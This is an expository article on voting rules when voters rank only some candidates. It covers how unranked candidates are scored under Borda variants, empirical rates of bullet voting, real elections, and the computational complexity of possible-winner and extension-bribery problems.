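# Social choice when voters leave alternatives unranked: how partial ballots change winners, stability and computational complexity

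## Ballots that leave candidates unranked

Social choice theory studies rules that turn the preferences of many people into one collective decision, such as the choice of a mayor or the membership of a committee. In the standard model, every voter ranks all the candidates in strict order from best to worst, and a voting rule uses these rankings to choose one or more winners. But when there are a dozen candidates, many people rank only two or three, and some electoral laws limit how many they may rank. A rule designed for complete rankings then needs a convention for handling the unranked candidates. Different conventions can elect different candidates from the same ballots, and they also change how much computation it takes to find a winner or check an outcome.

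### The forms a ballot can take

A *complete ranking* places every candidate in strict order. A *truncated ballot* ranks some top candidates in strict order and leaves the others unranked. A truncated ballot that names only one candidate is a *bullet vote*. An *approval ballot* lists the candidates a voter accepts, without ordering them.

*Campaigns for Lazy Voters* (Baumeister, Faliszewski et al., 2012) gives a more general definition, in which the unranked candidates need not come last. With m candidates, a (t, b)-doubly-truncated ballot ranks t candidates at the top and b at the bottom, and leaves the other m − t − b unranked in between. If b = 0, the ballot is top-truncated, the ordinary short list. If t = 0, it is bottom-truncated, which suits a voter who would be content with most of the candidates but dislikes a few.

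Here are three voters' preferences over candidates a, b, c and d in each form. Braces enclose candidates that the voter does not rank against each other.

| Voter | Complete | Top-truncated | Bottom-truncated | Doubly-truncated | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c > d | a > b > {c, d} | {a, b, c} > d | a > {b, c} > d | {a, b} |
| 2 | b > d > a > c | b > {a, c, d} | {b, d} > a > c | b > {a, d} > c | {b} |
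| 3 | c > a > d > b | c > a > {b, d} | {a, c, d} > b | c > {a, d} > b | {a, c} |

Voter 1's approval ballot has the same two names as the top-truncated one and loses only the preference for a over b. Voter 2's approval ballot loses nothing. Truncation can also lose no information. A voter who ranks three of four candidates has in effect ranked all four, provided the absent one counts as last. In a three-candidate race, then, only bullet votes lose information.

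### Three readings of an unranked candidate

Suppose voter 1 hands in the list a > b. Nothing on the paper settles what this voter thinks of c and d.

The usual convention puts c and d in a tie below b. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, include this in the definition of a top-truncated vote. The voter ranks the top candidates in strict order, prefers each of them to every truncated candidate, and is indifferent among the truncated candidates. Baumeister and colleagues defend the same assumption by arguing that voters are likely to know who their favorites are.

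Leaving a candidate unranked can also mean that the voter finds that candidate unacceptable. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), which concerns electorates that make a series of decisions, allows voters to rank only the candidates they find acceptable. A voter who leaves c and d unranked then rejects them, rather than just liking them less than b. The difference doesn't affect head-to-head comparisons, but it matters in rules that count how many voters accept a candidate, because a rejected candidate should get no support from this voter however far down the ballots the count goes.

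A voter may also have no view of c and d. Faliszewski and colleagues treat Formula 1 seasons as elections, with each race as a vote that ranks the drivers in order of finish. A driver who does not finish a race, perhaps because the engine failed, is missing from that ranking, but this does not imply that the car was slow.

| Pair | Tied below | Unacceptable | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a over b | a over b | a over b |
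| a and c | a over c | a over c, c rejected | open |
| a and d | a over d | a over d, d rejected | open |
| b and c | b over c | b over c, c rejected | open |
| b and d | b over d | b over d, d rejected | open |
| c and d | indifferent | both rejected, no order stated | open |

The last column treats the voter's other preferences as unknown and assumes only that a is ranked above b. Half of the 24 complete rankings of four candidates meet this condition, so 12 remain possible. Research on who could still win an election mostly assumes that the voter also prefers a and b to the rest, so only the order of c and d is unknown. That leaves two *completions*, complete rankings that keep the voter's list on top: a > b > c > d and a > b > d > c.

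The treatment of unranked candidates can change who wins a pairwise comparison. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 480 ballots over three candidates, A, B and C, of which 50 are bullet votes. If unranked candidates are treated as tied below the listed ones, a bullet vote for A counts as a preference for A over B, and B beats A by 240 to 230. If their positions are treated as unknown, only ballots that rank both A and B count in the comparison, and B wins by 230 to 200. If fifteen bullet votes for A are added, A wins by 245 to 240 under the first treatment, but B still wins under the second because the new ballots don't rank B.

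Zhang (2026), in *Ranking with Confidence*, argues against treating unranked candidates as tied for last, which the paper calls "bottom-imputation", because it turns neutrality or lack of knowledge into disapproval. Under rules that award points by position, it penalizes the candidates whom voters leave out and so encourages strategic short lists. Under rules that compare candidates two at a time, it inflates losses and can prevent a *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who beats every rival head to head, from being identified. Zhang instead uses the ballots that rank both candidates in a pair to estimate the probability that one ranks above the other.

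The criticism of the tie is sound when voters really don't know the candidates. But counting only the ballots that rank both candidates assumes that the voters who cast them judge the two as everyone else would. Suppose only ten of a thousand voters have heard of candidate x, and all ten rank every candidate, with x first. Only those ten ballots count in comparisons involving x, so x beats every other candidate.

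### What voters mean by a short list

There is little evidence about which reading fits real voters. After the 2013 city election in Minneapolis, a polling firm asked voters who had marked only a first choice why they had stopped there, with a separate yes-or-no question for each reason. The City of Minneapolis' *Exhibit A Part 2 2013 Post Election Survey Summary Results* (2013) reports the answers of 142 such voters. Of these, 61% said they did not know enough about the other candidates, 36% found none of the others acceptable, 38% wanted to give their favorite an advantage, and 35% had not understood that part of the ballot. The last two reasons do not show what a voter thought of the unranked candidates. With a sample this small, the percentages could easily be off by eight points.

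*Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries* (Hutchinson and Mohamud, 2025), an analysis for the electoral reform group FairVote, reports a later poll in which 87% of New Yorkers who ranked only one candidate agreed that this "was the only candidate I liked". Their answer suggests that they rejected the others, but a voter who never looked at the others could also agree.

Campaigns also influence how many candidates voters rank. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, according to McCune and colleagues, Sarah Palin encouraged her supporters to rank only her, and 36% did. FairVote's *Data on RCV* cites Australian research in which as many as 72% of Labor voters ranked a single candidate where the party's leaflets had recommended it. McCune and colleagues know of no study that thoroughly examines why voters cast short ballots. Any large electorate probably contains voters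 of all three kinds, and a rule has to apply one convention to all of them.

### Anchoring: when an unranked candidate is better than a listed one

The tie, the rejection reading and the milder version of ignorance all assume that the voter prefers every listed candidate to every unranked one. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots*, drop that assumption. They have in mind online platforms that show options one after another, where people may use an early option as an anchor for judging later ones.

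In this model, each voter has a complete ranking in mind and a threshold that separates acceptable candidates from the rest. The candidates appear one at a time. The voter keeps each acceptable candidate who is better than everyone shown so far, never withdraws a candidate once kept, and at the end submits the kept candidates in their true order. For example, a voter might prefer a to b, b to c and c to d, find the first three acceptable, and see the candidates in the order c, a, b, d. This voter keeps c, who is acceptable and comes first, and then a, who is better than c. The voter leaves out b and d because both are worse than a. The resulting ballot is a > c. Reading the unranked b as unacceptable or as tied below c would be wrong, because the voter finds b acceptable and prefers b to c.

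Fioravanti and Terzopoulou then ask which voting rules elect the same winners regardless of the order in which candidates are presented. They prove that a rule has this property exactly when it uses only the first name on each ballot. One such rule is plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins. These rules have the property because a voter's true favorite is acceptable and beats every other candidate, so it tops the ballot in any order of presentation. The converse follows from two observations.

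- If a voter sees the candidates from best to worst, the favorite comes first, nothing later can beat it, and the ballot is a bullet vote.
- Every possible list can arise, because a voter who accepts exactly the candidates on it and sees the field from worst to best will keep all of them.

Any two sets of ballots with the same first choices can each arise under some presentation order, and under the best-to-worst order both shrink to the same bullet votes. A rule that ignores the presentation order must therefore give both sets the same winners. The problem is worse with approval ballots, which do not show which candidate is the voter's favorite. For these ballots, the same two researchers showed earlier that only a rule that always returns the same winners is safe.

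The theorem requires invariance across every order for every voter. This is a strong condition, and Fioravanti and Terzopoulou note that more rules would satisfy it if the set of orders were restricted. The voter behavior in the model is also an assumption. The field evidence they cite for contrast effects comes from evaluators who assess candidates in sequence, whereas someone with a paper ballot can see all the names at once and go back. The result is therefore better read as a warning about interfaces that present candidates one at a time than as a description of ordinary elections. It does show that "unranked means worse" is a hypothesis about how people fill in ballots, and that it can be false even for a voter who reports honestly.

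### How common short lists are

Nearly everywhere that voters may leave candidates unranked, few rank them all. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, fewer than 4% of voters ranked every candidate in city council elections from 2007 to 2017, according to Hoffman and colleagues, cited in *Simulating Single Transferable Voting for the Colorado House of Representatives* (2026). Faliszewski and colleagues note that in the Irish constituencies of 2002 with public data, which had 9 to 14 candidates each, most voters ranked only their top candidates. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) mentions a handful of elections in the Australian state of Victoria as an exception to this pattern.

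Most recent figures come from the United States, where "ranked-choice voting" usually means repeatedly eliminating the weakest candidate. McCune and colleagues report that the median share of bullet votes in American elections without a strong majority candidate is 35% with three candidates and 34% with four. These figures come from a study of about 4,000 ranked elections, political and otherwise, which the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy describes in *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*. FairVote's running data are similar, with a median of 68% of voters ranking more than one candidate, and 74% where at least five are running.

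The share of voters who rank only one candidate varies a good deal between contests. In Washington, DC, which first used ranked ballots in 2026, about 36% of voters in the Democratic primary for mayor ranked only one candidate, compared with about 20% in the Ward 1 council primary. These figures are from FairVote's *Most Washington, DC voters ranked 2+ candidates in primary election* (2026), which draws on the official ballot records. Supporters of the two leading candidates for mayor were less likely to rank a second candidate than other voters were (62% against 80%), perhaps because they expected never to need one. The same pattern appears in Minneapolis, where the Minnesota Star Tribune (2025) found that about 18% of ballots in a 16-candidate race for mayor ranked only the incumbent.

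Some truncation is involuntary, because several jurisdictions cap the number of candidates a voter may rank, as Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*. New York City's cap is five. In its 2025 Democratic primary for mayor, which had eleven candidates, 78% of voters ranked at least two and 48% used all five places, by Hutchinson and Mohamud's count. The voters who used all five may have stopped there more because of the cap than because of their views of the other six candidates.

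### Easy and hard problems

Much of the research on truncated ballots concerns computation and uses a few terms from complexity theory. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, here the ballots and the candidates. Computer scientists treat problems that can be solved in polynomial time as easy. For example, with n ballots and m candidates, counting first choices takes n steps, and comparing every pair of candidates takes roughly n·m² steps.

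Other problems seem to require a search. Suppose 20 voters each leave five candidates unranked, and we want to know whether candidate c could win once they fill in the rest. Each voter has 5! = 120 ways to do so, which makes 120²⁰ combinations, about 4 × 10⁴¹. But given one combination in which c wins, a single run of the voting rule confirms that the answer is "yes". The class NP consists of problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP consists of those where every "no" has such a proof. Whether c wins under *all* combinations is a coNP question when the rule is easy to compute, because one combination in which c loses proves that the answer is "no".

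A *reduction* from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time algorithm that converts any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would then solve X as well, so Y is at least as hard as X. Baumeister and colleagues give an example in which the instance barely changes. In coalitional manipulation, some voters have fixed complete rankings, and a group of manipulators seeks rankings that make their candidate win. If voters with empty ballots replace the manipulators, the question becomes whether the candidate can win under some completion of those ballots. This question is therefore hard under any voting rule for which manipulation is hard.

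A problem is *NP-complete* if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it; *coNP-complete* problems are defined the same way for coNP. Neither kind has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem with short proofs for "yes" also has a fast solution. NP-complete problems do not all need exponential time, although they are often described that way. In October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported on his weblog, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in logic. The algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, which is less than exponential but more than any polynomial.

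Completeness is also a worst-case notion, and real elections can be far from the worst case. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time that is exponential only in a chosen parameter k and polynomial in the size of the input. The number of candidates is a natural parameter, since elections tend to have few candidates and many voters. With k = 10 candidates and n = 1,000,000 ballots, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ·n steps needs about a billion, which a modern computer can handle easily, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10⁶⁰, which is infeasible.

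### Four tasks

*Winner determination* is the task of computing the outcome from the ballots as cast. For most rules in practical use, this is computationally easy whether or not ballots are truncated, provided the rule specifies how to treat unranked candidates.

When ballots are incomplete, a *possible winner* is a candidate who wins under at least one way of completing them, and a *necessary winner* is one who wins under every way. Who could win matters in practice even where the law requires complete rankings because, as Baumeister and colleagues observe, voters who have only a short list in mind will then probably rank the remaining candidates arbitrarily.

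Voters and campaigns may also try to influence the result. A voter can leave a rival unranked, and a campaign can persuade friendly voters to add a name to their ballots. Baumeister and colleagues call this *extension bribery* when each added name has a cost and the campaign wants to win at the lowest total cost. The cost need not be money, and the campaign extends voters' stated preferences without changing them. Under elimination rules, counting the ballots round by round is easy, but *Simpler Than You Think* (Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson, 2026) lists three related problems as NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP): determining whether strategic voting can change the outcome, computing the exact margin of victory, and predicting the outcome of an election with incomplete ballots.

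*Verification* means checking whether a proposed outcome, often a committee, has some desirable property, such as giving every large group of like-minded voters a representative. It can be harder than producing a good outcome. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* shows that several rules keep their guarantees of fair representation when voters submit short lists, but checking whether a given outcome meets some of these guarantees can become coNP-complete even if each ballot omits just two candidates.

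## How many points an unranked candidate gets

A rule that compares candidates two at a time can be applied once unranked candidates are treated as tied below the ranked ones. A rule that awards points by position must also specify how many points each tied candidate gets.

A *positional scoring rule* for m candidates has a scoring vector (α₁, α₂, …, αₘ) whose entries never increase from left to right. On a complete ranking, the candidate in position i receives αᵢ points, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Plurality voting uses the vector (1, 0, …, 0). The *Borda count* uses (m−1, m−2, …, 0), so with four candidates the points are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

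If a ballot lists only t candidates, those candidates receive α₁ to αₜ as usual, and there are three common ways to score the others.

- *Pessimistic scoring* gives each unranked candidate αₘ, the lowest score.
- *Optimistic scoring* gives each of them αₜ₊₁, the score of the next free position.
- *Average scoring* gives each of them the mean of αₜ₊₁ to αₘ, so that they share equally the points the voter did not assign.

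In the Borda count, if a voter ranks t of the m candidates, each unranked candidate gets 0 points under pessimistic scoring, m−t−1 under optimistic scoring and (m−t−1)/2 under average scoring. The three schemes agree under plurality voting, because only the top position earns points. They differ most under anti-plurality voting, where the scoring vector is (1, …, 1, 0) and the candidate with the fewest last places wins. With four candidates, a ballot that ranks only a gives a point to a alone under pessimistic scoring, but under optimistic scoring it gives all four candidates a point and so has no effect.

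### A Borda example

Seven people vote on candidates a, b, c and d. Four list only a, and three list b > c > a. The three longer lists are effectively complete, since only d is missing.

| Candidate | Pessimistic | Average | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| b | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| c | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| d | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Candidate a gets 3 points from each of the four bullet votes and 1 from each of the three longer lists, for a total of 15 under every scheme. Candidate b gets 9 points from the longer lists, plus 0, 1 or 2 from each bullet vote depending on the scheme, for a total of 9, 13 or 17. Optimistic scoring therefore elects b, although four of the seven voters put a first.

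A majority's favorite can lose under the Borda count even when all rankings are complete. If the four supporters of a had all ranked b second, b would have 17 points under any scheme. Optimistic scoring gives b the same 17 points even though none of the four ranked b. If they had completed their ballots, b would have needed at least 7 of the 8 points available from them to beat a, which requires at least three second places and a third place.

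Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021), in *The Borda class*, explain where the three schemes come from. On a complete ranking, a candidate's Borda points equal both the number of candidates ranked below it and m−1 minus the number ranked above it. These two counts can differ when a ballot is truncated. An unranked candidate on a ballot with t names has no candidates below it and t above it, so the first count gives 0, the pessimistic score, and the second gives m−1−t, the optimistic score. The average scheme uses the midpoint.

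Average scoring also ranks the candidates by the sum of their margins over the other candidates. In the example, a has margins of 1, 1 and 7 over b, c and d, which add up to 9. The margins of b over a, c and d are −1, 3 and 3, which add up to 5. Half of each sum plus the constant 10.5 gives the totals of 15 and 13 in the table.

### Electing a candidate who loses to everyone

A *Condorcet loser* is a candidate who loses to every rival head to head. The Borda count never elects one when rankings are complete, and average scoring preserves this guarantee for truncated ballots. A Condorcet loser's margins are all negative, so their sum is negative. Each candidate's margin over a rival cancels the rival's margin over that candidate, so the sums for all candidates add up to zero. Some other candidate must therefore have a positive sum and a higher score.

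Pessimistic scoring does not preserve the guarantee. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example with nine voters, four of whom list only a. The other five rank all four candidates, placing a last and ordering the rest so that b, c and d get 10 points each. Candidate a loses every pairwise comparison by 5 to 4 but wins the election with 12 points.

Optimistic scoring can also elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, give an example with 14 voters and three candidates. Four voters rank A first and split evenly over who comes second, five list only B, and five list only C. B and C each beat A by 5 to 4. But A wins under optimistic scoring with 18 points to 17 for each rival, because every ballot that lists only B or only C also gives A the one point for second place.

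### Principles that single out each scheme

Terzopoulou and Endriss also look for axioms, formal requirements on a voting rule, that separate the schemes. They start from four conditions that together characterize positional scoring rules:

- It makes no difference who cast which ballot.
- It makes no difference what the candidates are called.
- If two electorates have winners in common, exactly those candidates win when the electorates vote together.
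- Enough copies of one electorate outweigh any fixed group of other voters.

Two more conditions, monotonicity and *top-cancellation*, lead to Borda. Monotonicity requires that a winner who swaps places with a better-placed candidate on some ballot become the only winner. Top-cancellation applies when all voters rank the same set of candidates strictly above everyone else and every head-to-head contest within that set is a tie. It requires that either all members of the set win or none do. The rules that satisfy all six conditions form the *Borda class*. They give the listed candidates m−1, m−2 and so on, and the unranked ones any score below that of the last listed candidate.

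The proof shows why consecutive listed candidates must be one point apart. Suppose one ballot lists a₁ to aₜ in that order, and a second ballot is a complete ranking that starts with the same candidates in reverse. Every pair of these candidates ties, so their totals must be equal. By an earlier theorem of H. Peyton Young, the complete ranking must give the usual Borda points, which differ by one between neighbors. The truncated ballot must cancel those differences, so its points must also differ by one.

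Nothing so far fixes the score of an unranked candidate. For that, each scheme has its own principle.

*Bot-indifference* requires that if a voter adds a candidate to the end of a list and that candidate doesn't win, the addition doesn't affect whether any candidate still missing from the list wins. Only a constant score for unranked candidates satisfies this, so bot-indifference leads to pessimistic scoring.

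*Dom-power* leads to optimistic scoring. Suppose a listed candidate and an unranked one tie for victory, and the voter then adds the unranked one at the end of the list. The voter preferred the listed candidate before and still does, so the tie should stand. The added candidate must therefore keep its score, so it must already have had the points of the next free position. Under the paper's formal axiom, which is stronger, such an addition may never change whether a listed candidate wins. Optimistic Borda violates this axiom. In the example above, b leads a by 17 to 15, but if two of a's supporters add d below a, they tie at 15. The informal principle is consistent with optimistic scoring and is enough to single it out.

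*Full-cancellation*, which requires all candidates to win if every pair ties head to head, leads to average scoring. If two voters list only a, a third ranks b > c > a and a fourth ranks c > b > a, every pair ties. Pessimistic scoring elects a, which gets 4 points while b and c get 3 each. Optimistic scoring elects b and c, which get 5 points each while a gets 4. Average scoring gives all three candidates 4 points, so they all win.

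If a voter really considers the unranked candidates tied, average scoring is the best justified of the three methods, because it uses only the comparisons the voter made and still protects against electing a Condorcet loser. Pessimistic scoring suits voters who mean to reject the candidates they leave out. Neither method fits voters who have not compared the unranked candidates with the listed ones. For such voters, Terzopoulou and Endriss had earlier proposed a "shortsighted" Borda rule, which falls outside the Borda class because it gives unranked candidates the same score as the last listed candidate.

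### Incentives to shorten or lengthen a list

How much a voter can help a favorite depends on the lead in points that the ballot gives the favorite over an unranked rival. With four candidates, the Borda leads are as follows.

| Names on the list | Pessimistic | Average | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under pessimistic scoring, a voter's favorite gets full points however few candidates the voter ranks, and ranking another candidate can only give points to a competitor. So a voter who cares mainly about the favorite should cast a bullet vote, which ranks only that candidate. Emerson (2013) points out in *The original Borda count and partial voting* that if every voter does this, the Borda count becomes a plurality vote, which Borda had criticized.

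Under optimistic scoring, the lead equals the length of the list, and shortening a list never helps the voter. *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox*, by Eric Kamwa (2022), proves this for every rule that adds up points in a single round. Suppose a voter prefers y to the current winner x and shortens the ballot from the bottom. If y stays on the list, y's points don't change, and x's points stay the same or rise. If both drop off, they get equal points, whereas y had at least as many as x before. So y never gains on x.

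Average scoring lies between these. A voter who shortens the ballot a > b > c > d to just a takes a point from b, leaves c's score unchanged and gives a point to d. This helps the voter if b is the main threat to a, but backfires if d is.

Optimistic scoring is popular with people who want voters to rank more candidates, but a longer list doesn't necessarily contain more information. In the first example, b beats a by 17 to 15. If three of a's four supporters add d, whom no other voter has listed, b loses a point on each of those ballots and a wins by 15 to 14, even if those three voters have no opinion of d.

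Fox and Bruyns object that the scheme pushes people who know only a few candidates to rank the rest insincerely. They also object that ballots of different lengths give out different numbers of points, which they think counts some voters more than others. But a ballot's total is a poor measure of its weight, because adding the same number of points to every candidate on the ballot doesn't affect who wins. The leads in the table are a better measure, and they show that short ballots lose weight under optimistic scoring but not under pessimistic scoring.

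### Slovenia, Kiribati and the Irish Green Party

Until 2021 Slovenia used a Borda count to elect the two members of its National Assembly who represent the Italian and Hungarian minorities. Under the old *National Assembly Elections Act*, a first place earned as many points as there were candidates, each later place earned one point less, and an unranked candidate got nothing. In the 2008 contest for the Italian seat, 1,337 valid ballots gave the five candidates a total of 15,137 points, according to the election commission's page on *National communities*. If every ballot had ranked all five, the total would have been 20,055. The average ballot gave about 11.3 points, slightly fewer than the 12 from a ballot that ranked three candidates. An amendment of February 2021 replaced the system with a single-round majority vote because the Borda count was too complex, according to GOV.SI's *Elections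 to the National Assembly*.

The Slovenian scale ended at 1, whereas the Borda vector above ends at 0. When rankings are complete, ending at 1 gives every candidate one extra point per ballot, which doesn't affect the result. When voters submit short lists, though, a candidate in last place gets a point that an unranked candidate does not, and this can change the winner. Fox and Bruyns recounted a 2018 council election in San Leandro, California, on such a scale, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for a blank. There were only two candidates, Aguilar and Thomas. Aguilar had more first places, 11,902 to 11,358, and would win on a scale of 1 and 0. But more of Thomas's supporters had left the opponent off the ballot, so Thomas won the recount by 30,286 points to 30,226.

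Members of parliament in Kiribati used a Borda count from 1979 until 2002 to choose the candidates for president. Each member ranked four names, however many people were standing, and the four with the most points went on to a popular vote. Baumeister and colleagues class this system as pessimistic, but the incentive to cast a bullet vote mattered less in Kiribati than in Slovenia because the rules fixed the length of the list.

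The Irish Green Party elects its leader by a *modified Borda count*. A ballot that ranks t candidates gives them t, t−1, …, 1 points and gives unranked candidates 0, so a bullet vote is worth 1 point. The winners are the same as under optimistic Borda, because on each ballot the two scores differ by m−t−1 for every candidate, ranked or unranked. Emerson holds that Borda proposed this scale, in which a voter's last preference earns 1 point. Fox and Bruyns instead read Borda's scheme as assuming complete ballots.

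The Irish Times' *How the Green Party leadership contest works* (2024) describes a count in which the party adds up the ranks each candidate receives, and the lowest total wins. Such a count has to treat a blank as the next rank down, because if a blank added nothing, a candidate whom nobody listed would win with a total of zero. When only two people stand, the party uses a simple majority vote instead. The modified Borda count would give the same result, since a ballot for one of two candidates puts that candidate one point ahead whether or not it names the other. *Election of Green Party Cathaoirleach, 2007* (Baker, 2008) records that the party also used a Borda count to elect its chairperson in a 2007 ballot of all members.

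### How often the scheme changes the winner

Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2023 under five versions of the Borda count. Three use the ordinary scale and treat unranked candidates pessimistically, optimistically (as in the modified count) or by averaging. The other two average on steeper scales. All five versions elected the same candidate in 384 elections, or 91%.

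One exception is the 2022 race for District 6 of the Alaska House of Representatives, between Vance, Flora and Bryant. Vance had 52% of the first-place votes, and 3,907 of the 4,960 voters who ranked Vance first ranked nobody else. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three positions, the ballot counts give these totals for the two leading candidates.

| Scheme | Vance | Flora | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
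| Pessimistic | 10,343 | 9,336 | Vance |
| Average | 11,259.5 | 11,352 | Flora |
| Optimistic | 12,176 | 13,368 | Flora |

Average scoring amounts to assuming that the voters who ranked only Vance would have split evenly between the other two candidates. Vance would win a Borda count of complete rankings if fewer than about 48% of those voters preferred Flora to Bryant and the other bullet voters split evenly. But 70% of the Vance voters who named a second choice chose Flora, so complete rankings would probably have elected Flora too, against the wishes of a narrow majority. Pessimistic scoring avoids that result here only because so many of Vance's supporters ranked no one else.

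The schemes differ far more in how often a group of voters could have gained by shortening their ballots. Fox and Bruyns find that this was possible in 46.6% of the elections with 0 points for unranked candidates (their pessimistic version), in 22.3% with averaging and in none with the modified count. The 46.6% would be somewhat lower on a scale ending at 0, because they use the scale that ends at 1, which adds opportunities of the San Leandro kind. The voters also filled in these ballots for an elimination count and might have listed other candidates under Borda. Few campaigns could use an opportunity that requires coordinating thousands of voters.

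The modified count is immune to truncation, but it was the version most often open to *compromise*, in which voters move a second choice above their favorite to stop someone worse. Compromise could have changed the winner in 20.4% of the elections, compared with 10% under the pessimistic version.

### Paying voters to add names

The scoring scheme also affects how hard extension bribery is. Baumeister and colleagues define an instance by a set of top-truncated ballots, a preferred candidate p, a budget B and a cost function δᵢ for each voter i. The campaign pays δᵢ(j) for voter i to add j names, where δᵢ(0) = 0 and the cost never falls as j rises. The cost depends only on the number of names added, on the grounds that the voter is indifferent among the unranked candidates. The campaign chooses the new names and their order, but they must come after the names already on the ballot. The problem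 is to decide whether p can win, possibly in a tie, at a total cost of at most B.

When every voter ranks all the candidates, there is nothing to add and the problem only requires counting the ballots, so any difficulty comes from truncation.

Besides scoring rules, the results cover two rules based on head-to-head comparisons. Under *maximin*, a candidate's score is the smallest number of voters who prefer that candidate to any one rival. Under *Copeland⁰*, a candidate gets a point for each rival they beat and nothing for a tie or a loss.

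| Cost of added names | Scoring rules, pessimistic | Borda, optimistic | Maximin | Copeland⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| One unit per name | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

When additions are free, the best plan under pessimistic scoring is to add p to every ballot that lacks p. This raises p's score and leaves the others unchanged, while adding anyone else could only help a competitor. The same plan is best for maximin, because adding p at the end of a ballot gives p one more supporter against each candidate still unranked there and takes none from anyone else.

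Under optimistic scoring, an unranked p already has the points of the next free position, so adding p to a ballot doesn't change p's score. It helps p by moving each candidate who is still unranked down a place. Since additions are free, the campaign should fill every ballot completely and then decide which rival to put last on which ballot. This is the coalitional manipulation problem, which is NP-complete for Borda. The reduction replaces each manipulator with a bullet vote for p.

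Copeland⁰ differs from maximin because it depends on which candidate in a pair has more supporters. A rival c who narrowly beats d loses a point if enough voters add d to lists that lack c. So p's campaign may want voters to add candidates other than p, though each of them may then win more pairwise contests.

These two hardness proofs for free additions use elections in which nearly all voters rank nearly all candidates, which real voters seldom do. Baumeister and colleagues therefore also prove that the problem is NP-complete when each added name has a price of one unit and no list has more than six names.

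### The exact-cover reduction for Borda

The proof for optimistic Borda is a reduction from *exact cover by three-element sets*, a standard NP-complete problem. Given 3k elements and a collection of three-element sets, the problem is to decide whether one can choose k sets so that every element belongs to exactly one of the chosen sets. The reduction turns each instance into an election as follows.

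1. Each element becomes a candidate. There are three further candidates: p, whom the campaign supports, and two fillers, x and y. This makes 3k + 3 in all.
2. For each set S there is one voter, who lists p and then the three members of S. The other 3k − 3 elements are unranked on this ballot, as are x and y.
3. Additional voters, with six names each, bring the totals to the required values: every element is exactly k − 1 points ahead of p, and neither filler is ahead of p.
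4. Each added name costs one unit, and the budget is k.

The extra voters in step 3 come in pairs. To raise a candidate c by a point, one voter lists c, y, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆ and another lists c₆, c₅, c₄, c₃, c, y. The positions of c add up to 6, those of y to 8, and those of each other candidate to 7. Further pairs of voters list the remaining candidates in blocks of six, one voter forwards and the other backwards, so these candidates' positions also add up to 7. Together, these ballots raise c by one point relative to the other candidates and lower y by one. Repeating this for different candidates produces the required totals with polynomially many ballots.

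Suppose the campaign now pays the voter for S to add x. While unranked on this ballot, x received the points of fifth place, and x is now ranked fifth, so x's score does not change. Neither does p's. But every candidate who is still unranked drops from the points of fifth place to those of sixth. Adding x therefore lowers the scores of all 3k − 3 elements outside S by one point each, while the three elements in S keep their scores.

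When k = 3, there are nine elements that each lead p by two points. If the campaign adds x to the ballots of three disjoint sets, each element loses one point for each of the two sets that don't contain it, and p ties for first place. If two of the sets share an element, that element loses at most one point and stays ahead of p.

Conversely, suppose the campaign succeeds within its budget. The 3k elements must lose at least k − 1 points each, or 3k(k − 1) in total. The campaign can add only k names, so each addition must take an average of at least 3k − 3 points from the elements. No addition can take more, and only adding a filler to a set voter's ballot takes that many. On the six-name ballots, for instance, at most 3k − 4 candidates can still lose points. Every addition must therefore put a filler on a set voter's ballot, and every element must lose exactly k − 1 points, which means that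 exactly one of the k additions takes no point from it. The additions must be on k different ballots, because adding both fillers to one ballot would spare the same three elements twice and leave them ahead. So the k sets for these ballots cover every element exactly once.

The construction depends on the fact that, under optimistic scoring, adding a name to a list changes the scores of candidates who are not on it. Bot-indifference rules out this effect. The problem stays easy under pessimistic scoring because the effect does not occur.

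### Approximate solutions

When voters have different prices, a campaign under pessimistic scoring only has to decide which voters to pay to add p. In a Borda count with five candidates, p gains three points from a voter who has listed one name, two from a voter who has listed two and one from a voter who has listed three. Finding the lowest total price that gives p enough points to catch up with the leader is a *knapsack problem*, with the prices as weights and the points as values. Baumeister and colleagues use a known approximation scheme for this problem. For any ε > 0, it finds a solution that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, in time polynomial in the size of the input and in 1/ε.

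Finding the exact minimum cost is NP-complete under both pessimistic and optimistic scoring if the scoring vector is part of the input and the prices can be large numbers written in binary. For any fixed scoring vector, which also fixes the number of candidates, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. In a five-candidate race, these hardness results therefore give a campaign's opponents little protection.

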